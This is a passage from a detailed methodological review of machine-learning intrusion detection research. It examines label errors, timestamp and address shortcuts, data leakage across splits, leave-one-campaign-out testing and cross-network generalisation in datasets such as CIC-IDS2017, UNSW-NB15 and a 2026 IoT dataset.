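To find out how often researchers overlook such problems, Flood and colleagues searched for papers from 2015 to 2023 that used at least one of their seven datasets to detect attacks or to fool a detector. They started with seven leading security conferences, then added other conferences on security, networking and data mining because they had found few papers on the less popular datasets. They excluded surveys of existing research and papers that mainly criticised how the field uses these datasets.

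For each paper, they judged whether its authors had assumed four things about the data. Counting the entries in their published table gives these totals:

| Assumption | Made | Partly made | Not made or not relevant | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columns vary enough within each attack class | 31 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Each class contains varied attacks | 29 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| No column gives attacks away by accident | 28 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
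| The labels are correct and clear | 33 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Twenty-three of the 38 papers made all four assumptions. Flood and colleagues found evidence that raw packets had been examined for only three papers, including the one by Jacobs and colleagues that introduced Trustee. Only three papers looked at misclassified flows to any extent. Two papers used corrected versions of the CIC datasets, though many of the others appeared before those versions existed.

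Some of the methods in these papers make sense only if the data are varied. SMOTE, for example, enlarges a small class by creating new rows partway between existing ones. Flood and colleagues tried it on the Heartbleed class in CIC-IDS2017, where the attacker sent the same number of bytes in most flows. SMOTE only reduced the share of these flows from 72.7% to 71.4%. In the corrected data, every flow has that same number of bytes, so every row SMOTE adds has it too.

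The totals depend on a strict rule that if a paper did not discuss a possible problem, the reviewers usually recorded that its authors had assumed it was absent. Some authors may have checked their data but left this out because conference papers have little space. The table is therefore good evidence that papers rarely report such checks, but weaker evidence that researchers rarely make them. Most of the judgements are also one person's, since one reviewer judged all the papers and a second judged only a random quarter of them.

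An unchecked assumption also does no harm if it is true, and Flood concedes that it is hard to tell how many of the 38 papers reached wrong conclusions. But given the condition of the data, it is unlikely that the assumptions held in most of them. *Pillars of Sand*, an earlier study by Engelen, Flood and colleagues, examined 67 attack classes in five datasets, including UNSW-NB15, and found at least one serious problem, such as wrong labels, failed attacks or artefacts, in 57 of the classes. In 41 classes, a problem affected more than half of the flows.

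## Removing shortcuts one group at a time: a 2026 study of connected devices

Flood and colleagues found out how much CADE relied on timestamps by deleting them. In *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, Uday Shankar Roy and Mahbuba Jahan Minu extended this check to groups of columns, which they removed from and added to a new dataset of traffic between connected devices. They repeated each test with four kinds of model. Their tables are detailed enough to check several of their explanations, and some fail the check.

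### Labels made from a clock and an address

The dataset, CyberFlowIoT-GICAP, comes from the University of Burgos in Spain. *Labelled IoT flow-based network traffic dataset for cyberattack detection* (Martínez, Cambra and colleagues, 2026) describes a small wired network of Raspberry Pi computers that acted as devices, a message hub and a control server. One machine launched all the attacks. For each capture, the researchers recorded normal traffic, ran one attack and noted when it started and ended.

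This produced 126 captures which, with a separate recording of normal traffic, contain 3,617,388 flows. The team recorded one type of attack after another, in time windows that don't overlap:

| Recording, in order | Captures | Flows | Share labelled as attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic | – | 849,395 | 0% |
| Floods | 43 | 960,657 | 61.79% |
| ARP spoofing | 8 | 70,915 | 86.08% |
| Forged device messages | 11 | 396,914 | 0.12% |
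| Scans | 30 | 130,229 | 39.28% |
| Password guessing | 6 | 31,824 | 0.70% |
| SQL injection | 6 | 105,107 | 32.17% |
| DNS beaconing | 22 | 1,072,347 | 0.15% |

In ARP spoofing, an attacker sends forged messages that make other machines route their traffic through the attacker's machine. In DNS beaconing, an infected machine contacts its controller through regular DNS lookups.

Martínez and colleagues usually labelled a flow as an attack if it overlapped the attack's time window and had the attacking machine at one end. For ARP spoofing they used the time window alone, because intercepted traffic may not show the attacker's address. The labels therefore depend on addresses and times rather than on what the traffic did, as in CIC-IDS2017. Roy and Minu counted 680,865 attack flows outside ARP spoofing and found that the attacking machine sent 99.5% of them and received the rest.

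### Four sets of columns

Roy and Minu discarded 17 administrative columns, including the recorded start of each attack, and sorted the other 81 into five groups. Six identify the machines, two give the ports, and 12 hold protocol details such as the browser name. Another 55 describe behaviour, such as packet sizes, gaps and durations, and six record the date and time.

The four models were LightGBM, a random forest, a neural network and a linear model. LightGBM builds "boosted" trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The linear model multiplies every column by a fixed weight and adds up the results. In the main test, Roy and Minu used a grouped split, with 80% of each attack's captures for training and 20% for testing. They did this three times with different random assignments. The table gives the average macro F1 over two classes, benign and attack, in percent:

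| Columns | Boosted trees | Random forest | Neural network | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All except time (75) | 88.36 | 89.11 | 88.66 | 89.86 |
| The same without addresses (69) | 88.07 | 89.09 | 88.65 | 89.33 |
| Behaviour only (55) | 92.58 | 92.59 | 92.55 | 90.62 |
| Behaviour and time (61) | 99.28 | 97.37 | 84.07 | 90.62 |

Three very different models scored within 0.04 points of each other when given only the behavioural columns. Roy and Minu conclude that the columns limit the score more than the choice of model does, which is plausible for this dataset.

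The level of these scores is much less certain. The standard deviation across the three runs was 8.18 points for each of the three models, so the variation almost certainly comes from which captures were in the test set. With only three runs, a conventional 95% confidence interval would extend about 20 points on either side of the average. The four-point gain from dropping ports and protocol details might still be real, because the runs presumably used the same captures for every set of columns. Scores from the individual runs would show whether it is, but Roy and Minu report only averages and spreads.

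### Why trees can use the clock

Picture five days of recording in a row:

benign – attack – benign – attack – benign

A decision tree can isolate both attacks by cutting this line at the start and end of the second and fourth days. A linear model gives time a single weight, so the effect of time on a flow's attack score can only rise or only fall as the days pass. This amounts to a single cut, with attacks on one side and benign traffic on the other. No single cut gets more than three of the five days right, which is no better than labelling every day benign.

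The share of attacks in the Burgos recordings rises and falls in much the same way. The linear model gave the timestamps some weight, but its score did not change. Trees can also combine time with behaviour, for example by treating small packets as hostile only on the days of the floods.

With timestamps included, the neural network's recall on floods fell from 99.89% to 72.52%, with a standard deviation of 47.57 points. Two almost perfect runs and one with a recall of about 18% would produce these figures, so training probably failed once. The drop is therefore not evidence that neural networks make no use of timestamps. *Time-Robust Evaluation for Multi-Dataset Intrusion Detection Reveals Temporal Shortcuts and Strong Baselines* (McCleary, 2026) tested neural networks that take sequences of traffic as input, using seven pooled datasets. Controls that shifted or hid the clock times lowered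 their macro F1 by 0.31 to 0.48.

### Separate captures, same days

With timestamps, the boosted trees scored 99.57% under a random split and 99.28% when no capture was in both the training and the test set. Separating the captures therefore did almost nothing to weaken this shortcut.

A grouped split by capture keeps near-copies apart, but a model can still use the recording time because all captures of one attack come from the same period. Suppose the team recorded floods at ten, eleven and twelve o'clock, and the eleven o'clock capture is in the test set. A tree trained on the other two can learn that traffic between ten and twelve is usually hostile, and this rule also covers the test capture. Researchers therefore also have to delete the time columns or hold out the whole attack campaign, as in the retest in the next section.

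Deleting columns alone is not enough either. *Individual Packet Features are a Risk to Model Generalisation* (2024) describes two studies that removed addresses but probably still had leakage, because they did not keep each session entirely within either the training set or the test set.

Timestamps are a shortcut in some datasets but not in others. Vela and Pellicer (2026), in *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, trained boosted trees on the Kitsune recordings using only ports, addresses and time. Macro F1 fell from 0.984 to 0.662 when they removed time, because each attack was recorded in a separate session. They found no such problem in UNSW-NB15, which also has time columns.

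### What behaviour alone reveals

Without addresses, ports, protocol details or times, recall varied enormously between attacks. The figures are percentages:

| Attack | Boosted trees | Random forest | Neural network | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floods | 99.94 | 99.96 | 99.89 | 94.01 |
| Scans | 99.92 | 99.96 | 99.83 | 91.91 |
| SQL injection | 99.97 | 99.99 | 99.97 | 99.77 |
| Password guessing | 92.75 | 98.41 | 66.03 | 28.82 |
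| Forged device messages | 88.56 | 88.84 | 86.47 | 45.90 |
| ARP spoofing | 35.66 | 35.66 | 35.52 | 35.48 |
| DNS beaconing | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Floods, scans and SQL injection thus remain easy to detect after the most obvious shortcuts are removed. Roy and Minu call these attacks' patterns "invariant", but the Burgos team used only one tool each for scans and SQL injection and kept the network's configuration the same, so the models may have learned the tools, as in CIC-IDS2017.

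The result for ARP spoofing probably reflects the labels as much as the models. All traffic inside the time window is labelled as an attack, including ordinary messages that the attacker only passed on and perhaps some that never reached the attacker. Such flows may look just like benign ones. All four models found almost exactly the same share, which suggests that about a third of the flows can be told apart from benign traffic and the rest cannot. Timestamps let a model learn the time window that defines the labels for this attack, and with them the boosted trees found 99.50%.

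### Did the models memorise the attacker's address?

With all columns except time, the three non-linear models each found 27.78% of the DNS beacons. Roy and Minu say the models did so "by memorizing the dedicated attacker IP address", and that recall fell to zero once this shortcut was gone, but their experiment does not establish this explanation.

The behaviour-only set leaves out the ports and 12 protocol details as well as the addresses. Roy and Minu also tested a set that lacked only the addresses, but they don't report recall on beacons for it. The dataset includes a column for the name of the server a client requested. If that column was among the 12, a model trained on the full set could have recognised the beacons by the server name they requested.

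A recall of 28% is also surprisingly low for a model that has memorised the attacker's address. Every beacon flow has the attacker's machine at one end, so a rule based on that address would have found them all. The figure may be based on very few flows, since recalls of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/3 in the three runs would give exactly the reported average and standard deviation (4.81 points) for all three models.

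Removing the addresses alone lowered the boosted trees' macro F1 by only 0.29 points and their attack recall by about one point. As in the nPrintML test, other columns may have contained the same signal. Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, show how misleading an unchanged score can be. They trained boosted trees on UNSW-NB15, removed suspicious columns in three steps, and tested each version on the same dataset and on CSE-CIC-IDS2018:

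| Columns removed | F1, same dataset | F1, other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Time-to-live | 0.997 | 0.049 |
| Also packet lengths | 0.997 | 0.028 |
| Also window sizes and the server's TCP flags | 0.997 | 0.812 |

The score on the original dataset did not reveal these differences. The 0.812 is somewhat inflated, because Atif and Ali chose the final columns by their results on the other dataset. Half of the test flows were attacks, so flagging every flow as an attack would have scored 0.667.

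Adding only the addresses to the behaviour columns, as Roy and Minu did with the timestamps, would test the address shortcut more directly.

### What random splitting changed

Roy and Minu repeated the test of the boosted trees with a random split of individual flows:

| Columns | Attack recall, separate captures | Attack recall, random split | Macro F1, separate captures | Macro F1, random split |
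|---|---|---|---|---|
| All except time | 80.60 | 93.49 | 88.36 | 87.99 |
| The same without addresses | 79.65 | 93.65 | 88.07 | 88.00 |
| Behaviour only | 89.25 | 94.45 | 92.58 | 88.65 |
| Behaviour and time | 99.86 | 99.42 | 99.28 | 99.57 |

They attribute the increases in recall, of up to 14 points, to leakage between flows from the same capture. For the behaviour columns, the published figures suggest a different explanation. Weighting the trees' recall on each attack with separate captures by that attack's share of all attack flows in the dataset gives 94.4%, almost exactly the recall under the random split. The random split therefore probably did not make individual attacks easier to detect. The test sets made from separate captures must have contained a larger share of the attacks that the trees miss, mainly ARP spoofing.

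The mix of attacks probably also explains part of the larger increases in the first two rows. Leakage may well account for the rest, since ports and protocol details can help a model recognise a particular capture.

Macro F1 did not rise with recall, because the random split also brought more false alarms. With behaviour columns, precision fell from 86.78% to 73.44%. Based on a calculation from the published figures, about 9% of benign flows in the random test set raised an alert. The two test sets also contain different benign traffic, so these results don't show that random splitting is the stricter method. A fair comparison would keep the mix of attacks and benign traffic the same in both.

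### Attacks that a single flow may not reveal

In the captures with DNS beaconing, benign flows outnumber beacons by 665 to 1, and each beacon is an ordinary lookup of 60 to 80 bytes. The columns can hold some information about the beacons even when recall is zero. Suppose beacons made up 15% of a group of similar flows, a hundred times their usual share. A model that raises an alert only when an attack is more likely than not would still label the whole group benign.

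Other command traffic hidden in DNS can be easy to detect from single flows. In *Striking Back At Cobalt*, Parssegny, Mazel and colleagues (2025) studied Cobalt Strike, a commercial security-testing tool that attackers also use. Their random forests detected its DNS traffic with an F1 close to 1, mainly because the amount of data it carried differed from that in normal lookups. They left out flow duration because delays were shorter in their virtual testbed than on the real internet. But their benign traffic came from other institutions' recordings, so some of the difference in size may also be an artefact.

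When the size doesn't reveal an attack, the timing of several flows might. *Temporal Analysis Framework for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2025) suggests looking for regular gaps between scheduled transfers. Suppose one device makes lookups at intervals of 60, 61, 59 and 60 seconds, and another at 3, 410, 27 and 160 seconds. The standard deviation divided by the mean is about 0.01 for the first device and 1.1 for the second. But flagging regular timing alone would cause false alarms on the Burgos network, because its harmless devices also send readings at regular intervals.

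El Mahdaouy and colleagues describe a way to add such context that takes little computation: keeping running statistics for each machine over a sliding window. The window must contain only past flows, or the detector uses information it would not have in live operation. Roy and Minu also recommend combining flows, but did not try it.

For each event in the Kitsune recordings, Vela and Pellicer counted how many ports and machines the sender had contacted in the past 60 seconds, and how many events it had caused. With these counts, macro F1 over seven classes rose from 0.394 to 0.932. Some of this gain may come from leakage, because they split the events at random and neighbouring events have almost the same counts.

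The counts also contributed to false alarms on real traffic. An early version of their system flagged all 111 events in a 16-second capture from their own computer, which they had checked by hand and found legitimate. One cause was the raw event count, which made a briefly busy machine look like it was under sustained attack. After they added a rate per second and retrained the model on more types of attack, the system labelled about 87% of the events as normal.

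## Holding out whole attacks and whole networks: a 2026 retest

Separating the captures barely weakened the clock shortcut in the Burgos recordings. A stricter test holds out a whole attack campaign (everything an attacker did in one run) and the other traffic recorded at the time. Campos ran this test on four datasets and also tested detectors on a different network from the one they were trained on. Most scores fell sharply, but leakage accounts for only part of the fall.

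### Why flows from one attack resemble each other

One run of an attack tool produces nearly identical flows, as in the password-guessing example. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* reports the same property in recordings from industrial plants, where each attack fills an unbroken stretch of time in which neighbouring records look alike. The resulting leakage inflates scores more when each row summarises a longer window, probably because neighbouring windows then share more data.

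Random splitting treats every row as an independent example, but 5,000 flows from one run of a tool may provide little more evidence than a single flow about how a detector will handle the next attacker. In *Machine Learning on Public Intrusion Datasets*, Catillo, Pecchia and Villano (2023) point out that random sampling also scrambles the order of events, which matters for neural networks with a memory, and can leave a rare kind of record out of the training or test set.

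Splitting an attack family by time may still leave near-copies of training flows in the test set, because one run of an attack can continue across the dividing line. Zaro trained detectors on the earliest 70% of each attack family in the corrected CIC-IDS2017 and tested them on the latest 30%. The random forest detected 99.5% of attack flows, boosted trees 99.8% and a neural network 96.2%, compared with at least 99.9% for all three under a random split.

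*Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) describes a dataset for which time-ordered splits cannot rule out that a detector has learned to recognise the capture session. Each class was captured in its own session, and every chronological split stays inside those sessions. The paper therefore treats the scores on that dataset as an upper bound.

### Leaving out one campaign at a time

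Campos and two co-authors had proposed leave-one-experiment-out testing in 2023 for predicting operating-system failures. For intrusion detection it works like this:

1. Put all flows from the same attack campaign in one group.
2. Train the detector on every group except one.
3. Test it on the group left out.
4. Repeat until each group has been the test set once, then combine the results.

This example uses three invented password-guessing campaigns and a simple detector. The detector flags a flow if its packet count is within two of the count for any attack flow in the training data.

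| Campaign left out | Attack flows | Packets per flow | Packets per flow in the other two | Flows detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 24–25 | 26–27 and 60–61 | 600 |
| B | 300 | 26–27 | 24–25 and 60–61 | 300 |
| C | 100 | 60–61 | 24–25 and 26–27 | 0 |

Under a random split, the training set would almost certainly contain flows from all three campaigns, and the detector would find every attack in the test set. Holding out one campaign at a time shows that the detector finds A and B because they resemble each other, but misses C completely. Its recall is 90% when averaged over flows and 67% when averaged over campaigns. The second figure is a better guide to how it would perform on a new campaign, although three campaigns are far too few for a reliable estimate.

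Public datasets rarely label flows by campaign, so Campos often had to use recording days instead. Each class also needs at least two campaigns, one for training and one for testing, but many attacks in CIC-IDS2017 took place only once, so Campos merged similar attacks. Heartbleed and four tools for overloading a web server became one denial-of-service class with five campaigns. Password guessing against two services became another class, and port scans were merged with infiltration. The botnet, the flood from several machines and the three web attacks still had one campaign each, so they could not be fairly tested as separate classes.

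### From 0.997 to 0.596

Campos got the near-perfect scores with a random 70/30 split and with ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the rows into ten random parts and tests on each in turn. With the 70/30 split, the random forest's F1 was 0.997 on CIC-IDS2017, the same as Elmrabit and colleagues had published in 2020, and 0.983 on UNSW-NB15, where they had reported 0.912.

Campos then left out whole campaigns, using random forests and boosted trees. The table gives the best F1 of each algorithm for telling attacks from benign traffic, and the precision and recall of the better one:

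| Dataset | Random forest, F1 | Boosted trees, F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017, original | 0.519 | 0.596 | 0.801 | 0.474 |
| CIC-IDS2017, corrected | 0.905 | 0.949 | 0.989 | 0.912 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018, original | 0.767 | 0.580 | 0.870 | 0.686 |

On the original CIC-IDS2017, even the best detector missed more than half of the attack flows. The figures for CSE-CIC-IDS2018 somewhat overstate the detectors' performance, because Campos had kept only 2 million of its roughly 13.5 million benign flows, and the omitted flows would have caused more false alarms.

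The results were worse when the detector also had to name the attack. The best F1 on the original CIC-IDS2017 was 0.506, and Campos reports one model that recognised no infiltration flows and only 0.5% of password-guessing flows. The published averages are consistent with a model that recognised about 74% of denial-of-service flows and almost nothing else.

The model's high score on cross-site scripting flows in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 was also suspicious, because the malicious code is in the text of a web request, which flow data do not contain. Campos suspects that the model had learned some incidental pattern in timing or size from the way the testbed produced the attack. If so, the pattern was present in both of the dataset's scripting campaigns, and leaving one out could not expose it.

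### What else changed besides the split

Campos concludes that near-perfect results in the literature are largely due to flawed evaluation, above all leakage. But the two sets of experiments differ in more than how the data was split.

The 0.997 came from a random forest with default settings and the 0.596 from boosted trees, so the fairer comparison is between the two random forests, 0.997 and 0.519. In the stricter test, Campos also limited the depth of the trees and discarded part of the benign training data, so that attacks made up a larger share. The depth limit may have hurt the forest, whose F1 rose from 0.289 at a depth of 3 to 0.519 at a depth of 10. It hardly affected the boosted trees, which stayed between 0.577 and 0.596. Discarding benign examples usually makes a detector raise more alerts, but these detectors raised too few. The changed settings probably explain only a small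 part of the drop. Running the same models under a random split would show how much.

A bigger difference is that the held-out campaigns often contained something new. Each of the five denial-of-service campaigns used a different tool, so the detector was always tested on a tool it had never encountered. Campos calls this a conservative test of whether a model has learned the category. Campos also argues that flow statistics do not preserve the differences between tools, but Engelen and colleagues found that their random forest had used such differences. Attacks with only one campaign were completely new to the detector when Campos held them out. Campos excluded them only from the test of naming attacks, so they presumably remained in the test that produced the 0.596.

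The benign label on Thursday's port scan probably lowered the score as well. When Campos left out Friday's scan, the training data would have contained tens of thousands of scan flows labelled benign and only 36 infiltration flows labelled attacks. A model trained on this data would probably miss Friday's scan, which makes up about 28% of all attack flows in the dataset. A random split hides the problem by placing most of Friday's correctly labelled scan flows in the training set.

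Zaro's results also suggest that new attacks matter a great deal. The averages from the test with one attack family left out hide large differences between families. The figures are percentages of attack flows detected, at a false-positive rate of about 1%:

| Family left out | Random forest | Boosted trees | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service, one machine | 98.8 | 97.9 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
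| Flood from several machines | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Port scan | 48.1 | 9.7 | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| Password guessing | 57.3 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 2.3 |

All four detectors found the flood from several machines, probably because it resembles the denial-of-service attacks that were still in the training data. The random forest found 48.1% of port scans on average, but this ranged from 81% to 85% in two runs to 23% to 26% in the other three, depending on which flows Zaro had sampled for training. Average detection of new families was higher on the corrected CSE-CIC-IDS2018, at 83% for the random forest, 71% for boosted trees and 29% for the convolutional network.

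Zaro's time-ordered split lowered detection by at most a few points, while leaving out a family lowered it by 0 to 100 points. The time-ordered split leaves parts of the same campaign in both the training and test data, so its small effect doesn't prove that leakage is harmless. In the Burgos recordings, where the held-out captures came from the same few tools, floods and scans remained almost perfectly detectable, as *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* reported. Held-out campaigns seem hard to detect mainly when they differ from the campaigns in training.

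The distinction between leakage and novelty also depends on what the score is for. If future attackers will run the same tool with the same settings, near-copies in the test set fairly represent what the detector will face. Most studies are meant to support broader claims, and for those a random split gives the detector information it would not have about the next attack.

### A better score on corrected data

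The same procedure gave an F1 of 0.949 on the corrected CIC-IDS2017. Campos takes this as a sign that errors in the original had badly damaged the models' ability to generalise. The high score also weakens the claim that near-perfect results come mostly from leakage. Campos gives no random-split score for the corrected data, but Zaro's four detectors reached an F1 of about 0.987 on it with a random split. Zaro cleaned the data differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that leaving out campaigns lowers F1 far less on the corrected data than on the original.

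The rise from 0.596 to 0.949 does not measure the effect of the corrections alone, because the two versions contain different attacks:

| Flows in Campos's samples | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 2,271,320 | 1,594,540 |
| Denial of service | 251,723 | 171,645 |
| Infiltration and port scans | 158,840 | 230,869 |
| Flood from several machines | 128,025 | 95,144 |
| Password guessing | 13,832 | 6,933 |
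| Web attacks | 2,180 | 104 |

Campos kept only successful attacks from the corrected version, removing failed connections that look much like benign traffic. The infiltration class gained 72,029 flows and a third campaign. The increase is close to the 71,262 scan flows that Pekar and Jozsa counted in Thursday's traffic, so the extra campaign is almost certainly that scan. The detector could now learn from one port scan and be tested on the other. Scans and infiltration make up 46% of the attack flows in the corrected sample, so this change strongly affects the total.

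Shallow trees did best on the corrected data. The boosted trees' F1 fell from 0.949 at a depth of 3 to 0.863 at a depth of 10, and the random forest's fell from 0.905 to 0.797. Deeper trees can fit finer details, some of which may have been specific to the campaigns in the training data. A researcher who chose the depth using a random split could easily miss this decline.

### Why UNSW-NB15 kept its score

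Scores on UNSW-NB15 hardly fell under the stricter split. For this dataset Campos reports balanced accuracy, the average recall across classes, which is 50% for random guessing between two classes and 10% between ten. The random forest reached 99.3% and the boosted trees 96.9% when they only had to separate attacks from benign traffic. When they had to classify traffic as benign or as one of nine types of attack, they scored 38.2% and 25.4% respectively.

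The first result may not mean that the forest had learned what attacks have in common. Campos divided this dataset into four groups, and every attack class appears in all four, so the forest was never tested on an unfamiliar kind of attack, unlike in CIC-IDS2017. It may also have used an artefact that all four groups share, such as the protocol and time-to-live patterns that Flood and colleagues found in this dataset, and leaving one group out would not reveal that.

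This is an inference, because the paper does not list all the columns Campos kept. Campos removed addresses and several columns that could reveal the label, including "ct_state_ttl", but names these only as examples and doesn't mention the plain time-to-live columns. Even deleting those might not settle the question, since Atif and Ali's detector still scored almost perfectly on this dataset without time-to-live but failed on another one.

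The poor result for naming attacks also has two possible explanations. Campos blames the rarity of some classes, several of which have under 1% of the flows. The other possibility is that some classes are too similar to tell apart. The forest labelled many Analysis, DoS and Shellcode flows as Exploits, and Flood and colleagues had found that many flows in the Shellcode and Exploits classes look identical. More examples would help with rare classes, but they would not help a classifier separate identical flows.

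Campos also trained a separate "expert" detector for each attack. In UNSW-NB15, all but one of these experts found more than 95% of their target flows. Campos doesn't report their precision, and an expert on Shellcode could reach high recall by also flagging the Exploits flows that look the same. In CSE-CIC-IDS2018, an expert raised recall on multi-machine floods from 0.2% to 68.4%, but about half of its alerts were wrong.

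### Training on one network and testing on another

Leaving out a campaign still keeps the network the same. CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 are a mild test of moving to another network, because the same institute made both with largely the same attack tools and the same flow software. Campos trained detectors on one and tested them on the other, using only the columns and labels that the two share:

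| Trained on | Tested on | Algorithm | Precision | Recall | F1, attack or benign | F1, naming the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2018 | Random forest | 0.897 | 0.683 | 0.776 | 0.376 |
| 2017 | 2018 | AdaBoost | 0.877 | 0.367 | 0.517 | 0.180 |
| 2017 | 2018 | XGBoost | 0.996 | 0.235 | 0.381 | 0.392 |
| 2018 | 2017 | Random forest | 0.538 | 0.401 | 0.459 | 0.759 |
| 2018 | 2017 | AdaBoost | 0.325 | 0.633 | 0.430 | 0.479 |
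| 2018 | 2017 | XGBoost | 0.256 | 0.295 | 0.274 | 0.813 |

AdaBoost and XGBoost are two kinds of boosted trees. XGBoost did better than AdaBoost when Campos held out attack campaigns from CIC-IDS2017, but it was the worst method at separating attacks from benign traffic on a new network, whichever of the two networks it was trained on. Unlike the ImageNet models, these methods did not keep their ranking on new data.

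The random forest trained on the 2017 data scored 0.776 on the 2018 data, slightly better than the best forest trained on the 2018 data with whole campaigns left out (0.767). Changing the network therefore lowered the score no more than removing the campaign did, probably because the 2017 training data included examples of every type of attack in the test, while the 2018 training data sometimes had none. Both datasets are the original versions with their known errors, so the absolute scores may depend as much on the labels as on the networks.

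### Why naming the attack can look easier

In the last three rows of the table, the F1 for identifying the type of attack is higher than the F1 for detecting an attack, even though identification is the harder task. XGBoost scored 0.813 on identification and 0.274 on detection. The two columns appear to measure different things. The detection F1 covers only the attack class, so correctly classified benign flows do not raise it. The identification F1 is consistent with a weighted average that includes the benign class.

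Benign flows make up 80.3% of Campos's CIC-IDS2017 sample. A program that labelled everything benign would find all of them with a precision of 0.803, which gives an F1 of 0.891 for the benign class. Its F1 on every attack class would be zero, so its weighted average would be

0.803 × 0.891 = 0.716

A program that labels every flow benign would have a binary F1 of zero. XGBoost's weighted F1 of 0.813 is only about 0.1 above that program's weighted F1, and AdaBoost's 0.479 is well below it. Only 42% of flows in the 2018 sample are benign, so the same program would score 0.248 there, which is why the effect is much weaker in the other direction. XGBoost's poor performance on the 2017 data is much clearer from its balanced accuracy, which was 0.286 when it had to name the attack.

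### Standard columns do not make networks alike

This kind of test is difficult because most pairs of datasets have different columns. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection*, published in 2026, compares UNSW-NB15 with ToN-IoT, which have only seven usable columns in common, such as duration and the number of bytes in each direction. It uses all available columns for tests within a dataset and these seven for tests between datasets. Any difference in score between the two kinds of test could therefore come from the missing columns as well as from the new network.

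Sarhan, Layeghy and colleagues (2020), in *NetFlow Datasets for Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, tackled this problem by converting the packet captures from four datasets, including UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, into flows with the same columns. In their first tests, detectors separated attacks from benign traffic about as well as with the original columns but were worse at naming the attack. Shared columns help with testing across networks, but Campos decided against using standardised data of this kind because each dataset is a single file that doesn't preserve the recording periods. Nobody can therefore hold out a campaign to test detectors properly within one network.

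Atif and Ali used a later version of these data with 43 columns. Their boosted trees scored 0.812 when trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. In the opposite direction the score was 0.073, because the detector found only 3.9% of the attacks. Atif and Ali suggest that most attacks in the 2018 data are floods and password guessing, which produce a lot of traffic. A detector trained on them may therefore learn to associate attacks with heavy traffic, whereas many attacks in UNSW-NB15 produce little. Atif and Ali did not check this explanation, but measuring recall for each type of attack would be an easy way to do so. Choosing the columns by the results in the first direction may also have widened the gap between the two scores.

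The retest also included RoBERTa, a language model that reads each flow as a line of text. On the 2018 data, it flagged 78% of the benign flows as attacks. Its F1 was 0.658, slightly lower than flagging every flow would have scored.

Detectors that learn without attack labels have trouble with new networks too. *Towards Model Generalization for Intrusion Detection* (Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues, 2021) tested four such methods on CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Each did well within one dataset, but accuracy dropped by an average of 25.6% when they were applied to the other. Differences in how the two datasets label attacks cannot have affected their training, so differences in the traffic are a more likely cause. For industrial devices, *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) cites a study of three datasets in which macro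 F1 fell by up to 30 points between datasets.

### Keeping the benign traffic at home

Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti (2022), in *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, argue that researchers should not move a whole detector to another network. They cite an earlier warning about the "immense variability" of networks, which means that normal traffic in one may look strange in another. They think attacks vary less, because a flood needs a lot of traffic on any network and an infected machine has to contact its controller.

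Their framework, XeNIDS, therefore takes benign traffic for both training and testing from the network that the detector is supposed to protect, and exchanges only the attacks. They converted four datasets to the same 12 columns and trained a separate random forest for each attack. These are the average F1 scores, in percent, with benign traffic from CTU-13, a dataset that contains only botnets:

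| Attacks in training | Attacks in the test | Botnets | Denial of service | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTU-13 | CTU-13 | 98.1 | – | – |
| CTU-13 | All four datasets | 80.0 | 38.1 | 49.7 |
| All four datasets | All four datasets | 98.8 | 99.9 | 98.9 |
| The other three datasets | The other three datasets | 99.9 | 99.9 | 98.9 |

The second row shows that the detectors handled new attacks poorly, and even these scores are probably too high. Apruzzese and colleagues used labelled samples of each unfamiliar attack to find the forest that recognised it best, which an organisation could not do for an attack it had never encountered. The description of the method also suggests that the average of 80.0 includes CTU-13's own five botnets. If it does, the average for the three botnets from elsewhere would be about 50.

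Some detectors did much better. Those trained on a 2019 collection of flooding attacks scored 99.5% on denial-of-service attacks across all four datasets. In a second experiment, detectors trained on ToN-IoT scored 82.1% on botnets, although ToN-IoT contains none. Some knowledge of attacks seems to transfer when the benign traffic stays the same.

The last row may be the least meaningful result, although it looks like the best. Every benign flow in that test comes from CTU-13 and every attack from another network, so any difference between the networks, such as typical connection times or the settings of the flow software, also separates attacks from benign traffic. Mahoney and Chan had faced the same danger when they added real traffic to the DARPA recordings. Apruzzese and colleagues write that such high scores "must be investigated". They compared detectors for one botnet across the four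 networks and found that the forests relied on different columns depending on where the benign traffic came from, and they could not rule out an artefact. In the second experiment, the same flow software had processed all four datasets and the scores were still at least 99.7%, so differences in software cannot be the only explanation.

They also describe a test that would settle the question, in which the owner of a network could infect some of its own machines with the botnet and check whether the detector flags them. They could not run the test themselves because it requires control of the network and the botnet's control servers no longer exist.

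### May a detector be retrained for each network?

The position of Apruzzese and colleagues implies an objection to every transfer test in this section. If a company would always train a detector on its own traffic, it doesn't matter that a model trained on one testbed fails on another. nPrintML's failure on a university campus would then show only that it needed retraining there. On this view, a benchmark tests a method of building detectors, and the detector trained for the benchmark isn't meant to be deployed.

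The objection is partly fair, and a poor transfer score alone does not show that a method is useless. But retraining a supervised detector requires labelled attacks from the new network, which most organisations don't have. Apruzzese and colleagues cite an estimate that a company can label about 80 malware samples a day, while a flow dataset has millions of rows. Using attacks from a public dataset avoids this work but creates the problem in the last row of the table above. Staging attacks on the company's own network would produce better data but involve many of the same difficulties as building a testbed.

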